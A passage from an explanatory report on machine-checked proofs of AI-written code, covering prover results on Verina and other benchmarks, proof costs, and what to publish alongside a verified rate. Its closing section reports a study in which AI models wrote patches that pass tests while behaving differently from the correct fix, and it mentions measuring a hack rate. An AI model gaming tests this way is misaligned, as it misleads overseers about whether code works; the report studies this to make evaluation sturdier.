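|---|---|---|
| Proved correct | 29 | 15.3% |
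| Passed the tests, but neither proved nor refuted | 113 | 59.8% |
| Passed the tests, but proved wrong | 0 | 0% |
| Failed a test | 10 | 5.3% |
| Never compiled | 37 | 19.6% |

The programs counted in the 59.8% have no verdict, so the figure is not evidence against unit tests. To show that the tests had accepted a wrong program, the model would have had to find an input on which the program breaks its specification and prove that it does, and it never managed this. Amrollahi and colleagues lean towards the explanation that the programs are correct, rather than that the model missed counterexamples, because the tasks are simple and the model is strong. They say the experiment measures missing evidence and does not estimate how often tests accept wrong programs.

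Newer systems leave far fewer cases undecided. *Eureka* (2026) gathers results on Verina tasks where the program is given and only the proof is missing. General-purpose language models proved 10.6% to 19.6% of the tasks with up to 128 attempts each. Goedel-Code-Prover, which was trained on this kind of task, proved 68.8%. Agents that revise their proofs using Lean's error messages all proved at least 84.7%.

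That last figure is from Aristotle, whose Verina score was given earlier as 96.8%. Shanker (2025), in *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA*, explains that the system proved 160 of the statements and disproved 23. The 96.8% counts both. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* describes one of the disproved tasks, in which a program returns the most frequent numbers in a list. The specification requires a particular order when two numbers are equally frequent, and the program does not always follow it. Aristotle gave the list [4, 1, 2, 1, 4] as a counterexample. No prover can legitimately prove such a task, so a score of 100% proved on the same version of the benchmark would be a warning sign.

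Ganguly and colleagues settled all 189 tasks in October 2026 with a team of agents built on Claude Fable 5. They also settled all 77 AlgoVeri tasks and 597 of 600 conditions from existing verification projects, nine of them by refutation. They started from programs that came with the benchmarks, so their results do not establish whether Opus 4.6's 113 undecided programs were correct. But the results suggest that a current prover could decide most of those programs.

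Proofs have also become cheap. Claude Opus 5.5 used Lean to prove all 1,325 theorems about the Rust programs in Serbanuta and colleagues' benchmark in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 each. When the benchmark appeared in May 2026, the best model proved 13.95% of the problems in a single attempt using Verus. The switch from Verus to Lean does not explain the difference. Using Verus, Opus 5.5 also proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs.

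GPT-6.1 Sol was the cheapest model to prove all ten theorems in a sample, at about $0.40 each. At that price, running a separate prover on all 200,000 submissions in a run like Tan's would cost around $80,000, plus extra for failed proofs. More correct programs would then earn a reward.

The kind of code tested also limits what a verified result shows. To find harder problems, Ganguly and colleagues had agents write Rust solutions to LeetCode exercises, translate them into Lean and propose theorems about them. The proofs must handle details that textbook versions leave out, such as numbers that overflow and loops that change an array. Given 30 minutes per statement, the same system that had solved nearly all of the older benchmarks proved 52.7% of 2,000 statements. It proved 84.1% of statements about edge cases but only 31.0% of explicit contracts. Some of the unproved statements may be false,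 since an AI agent wrote them. Even this collection covers only single functions with simple data and excludes hash tables and programs that keep state between calls.

Machine-checked proofs are beginning to cover larger pieces of software. According to its title, *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes a six-week port of a verified C compiler to Lean using coding agents, though a port starts from an existing specification and proof. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* reports that the company's own prover scored 94% on 100 tasks from real verification projects. Most benchmarks still consist of programming exercises or software that somebody had already verified. *P³* (2026) introduces a benchmark built from ordinary GitHub libraries, in which the model receives a specification and writes both the code and the proof.

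In nearly all of these results, the specification came with the task. The best model in May 2026 wrote a correct specification for 48.31% of the Rust problems, and produced the specification, program and proof together for 5.29%. Newer models would do better, but a proof-checked reward can be used only on code for which someone has written and tested a specification, and most everyday software has none.

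### What to report with a verified rate

A percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which tasks were counted and which version of the benchmark was used. In Sosso and colleagues' audit of *CLEVER*, the benchmark with 80 faulty specifications, the agents completed at most 59 of the 161 tasks (37%) under the benchmark's own rules, but the best agent reached 96.2% on tasks whose specifications and other fixed parts were sound. A benchmark's name may also be ambiguous. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list five widely used versions of miniF2F and note that papers often don't specify which one they used.

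Anyone who publishes a verified rate should therefore publish these facts with it:

- how many results the system proved, refuted and left undecided, and which tasks the author excluded
- the exact version of the benchmark
- who wrote the specifications, and what share of them passed tests with wrong outputs
- the versions of the verifier and libraries, the permitted axioms, and the kernels that rechecked the proofs
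- which parts of the running software the proofs cover, and how the author compared the verified program with the one that runs
- the hack rate, with the stricter check and the number of results examined
- the share of programs that pass withheld tests

The accepted files should be public too, since otherwise nobody can repeat any of this.

Withheld tests are useful even for proved programs because they fail for different reasons. They run the actual program, so they can expose a weak specification or a faulty translation. The two verdicts should appear together:

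| | Passes the withheld tests | Fails a withheld test |
|---|---|---|
| Proof accepted | Probably correct | The specification is weak, the running program differs from the proved one, or the test is wrong |
| No proof | Possibly correct, but unproved | Probably wrong |

Someone should examine every case in the top right cell. If there are many, the verified rate is too high, even if the kernel checked every proof correctly.

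The tests must be kept out of the reward and hidden from the model, and they also need checking. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) asked AI models to write patches for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that would pass a task's tests but behave differently from the official fix. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%, so a test suite that seems adequate against one model may be inadequate against the next. Asking a language model for better tests is not enough, because 61.9% of the new tests it wrote rejected the official fix. Before anyone relies on a withheld test, it should be shown to accept a correct solution and reject at least one incorrect solution.
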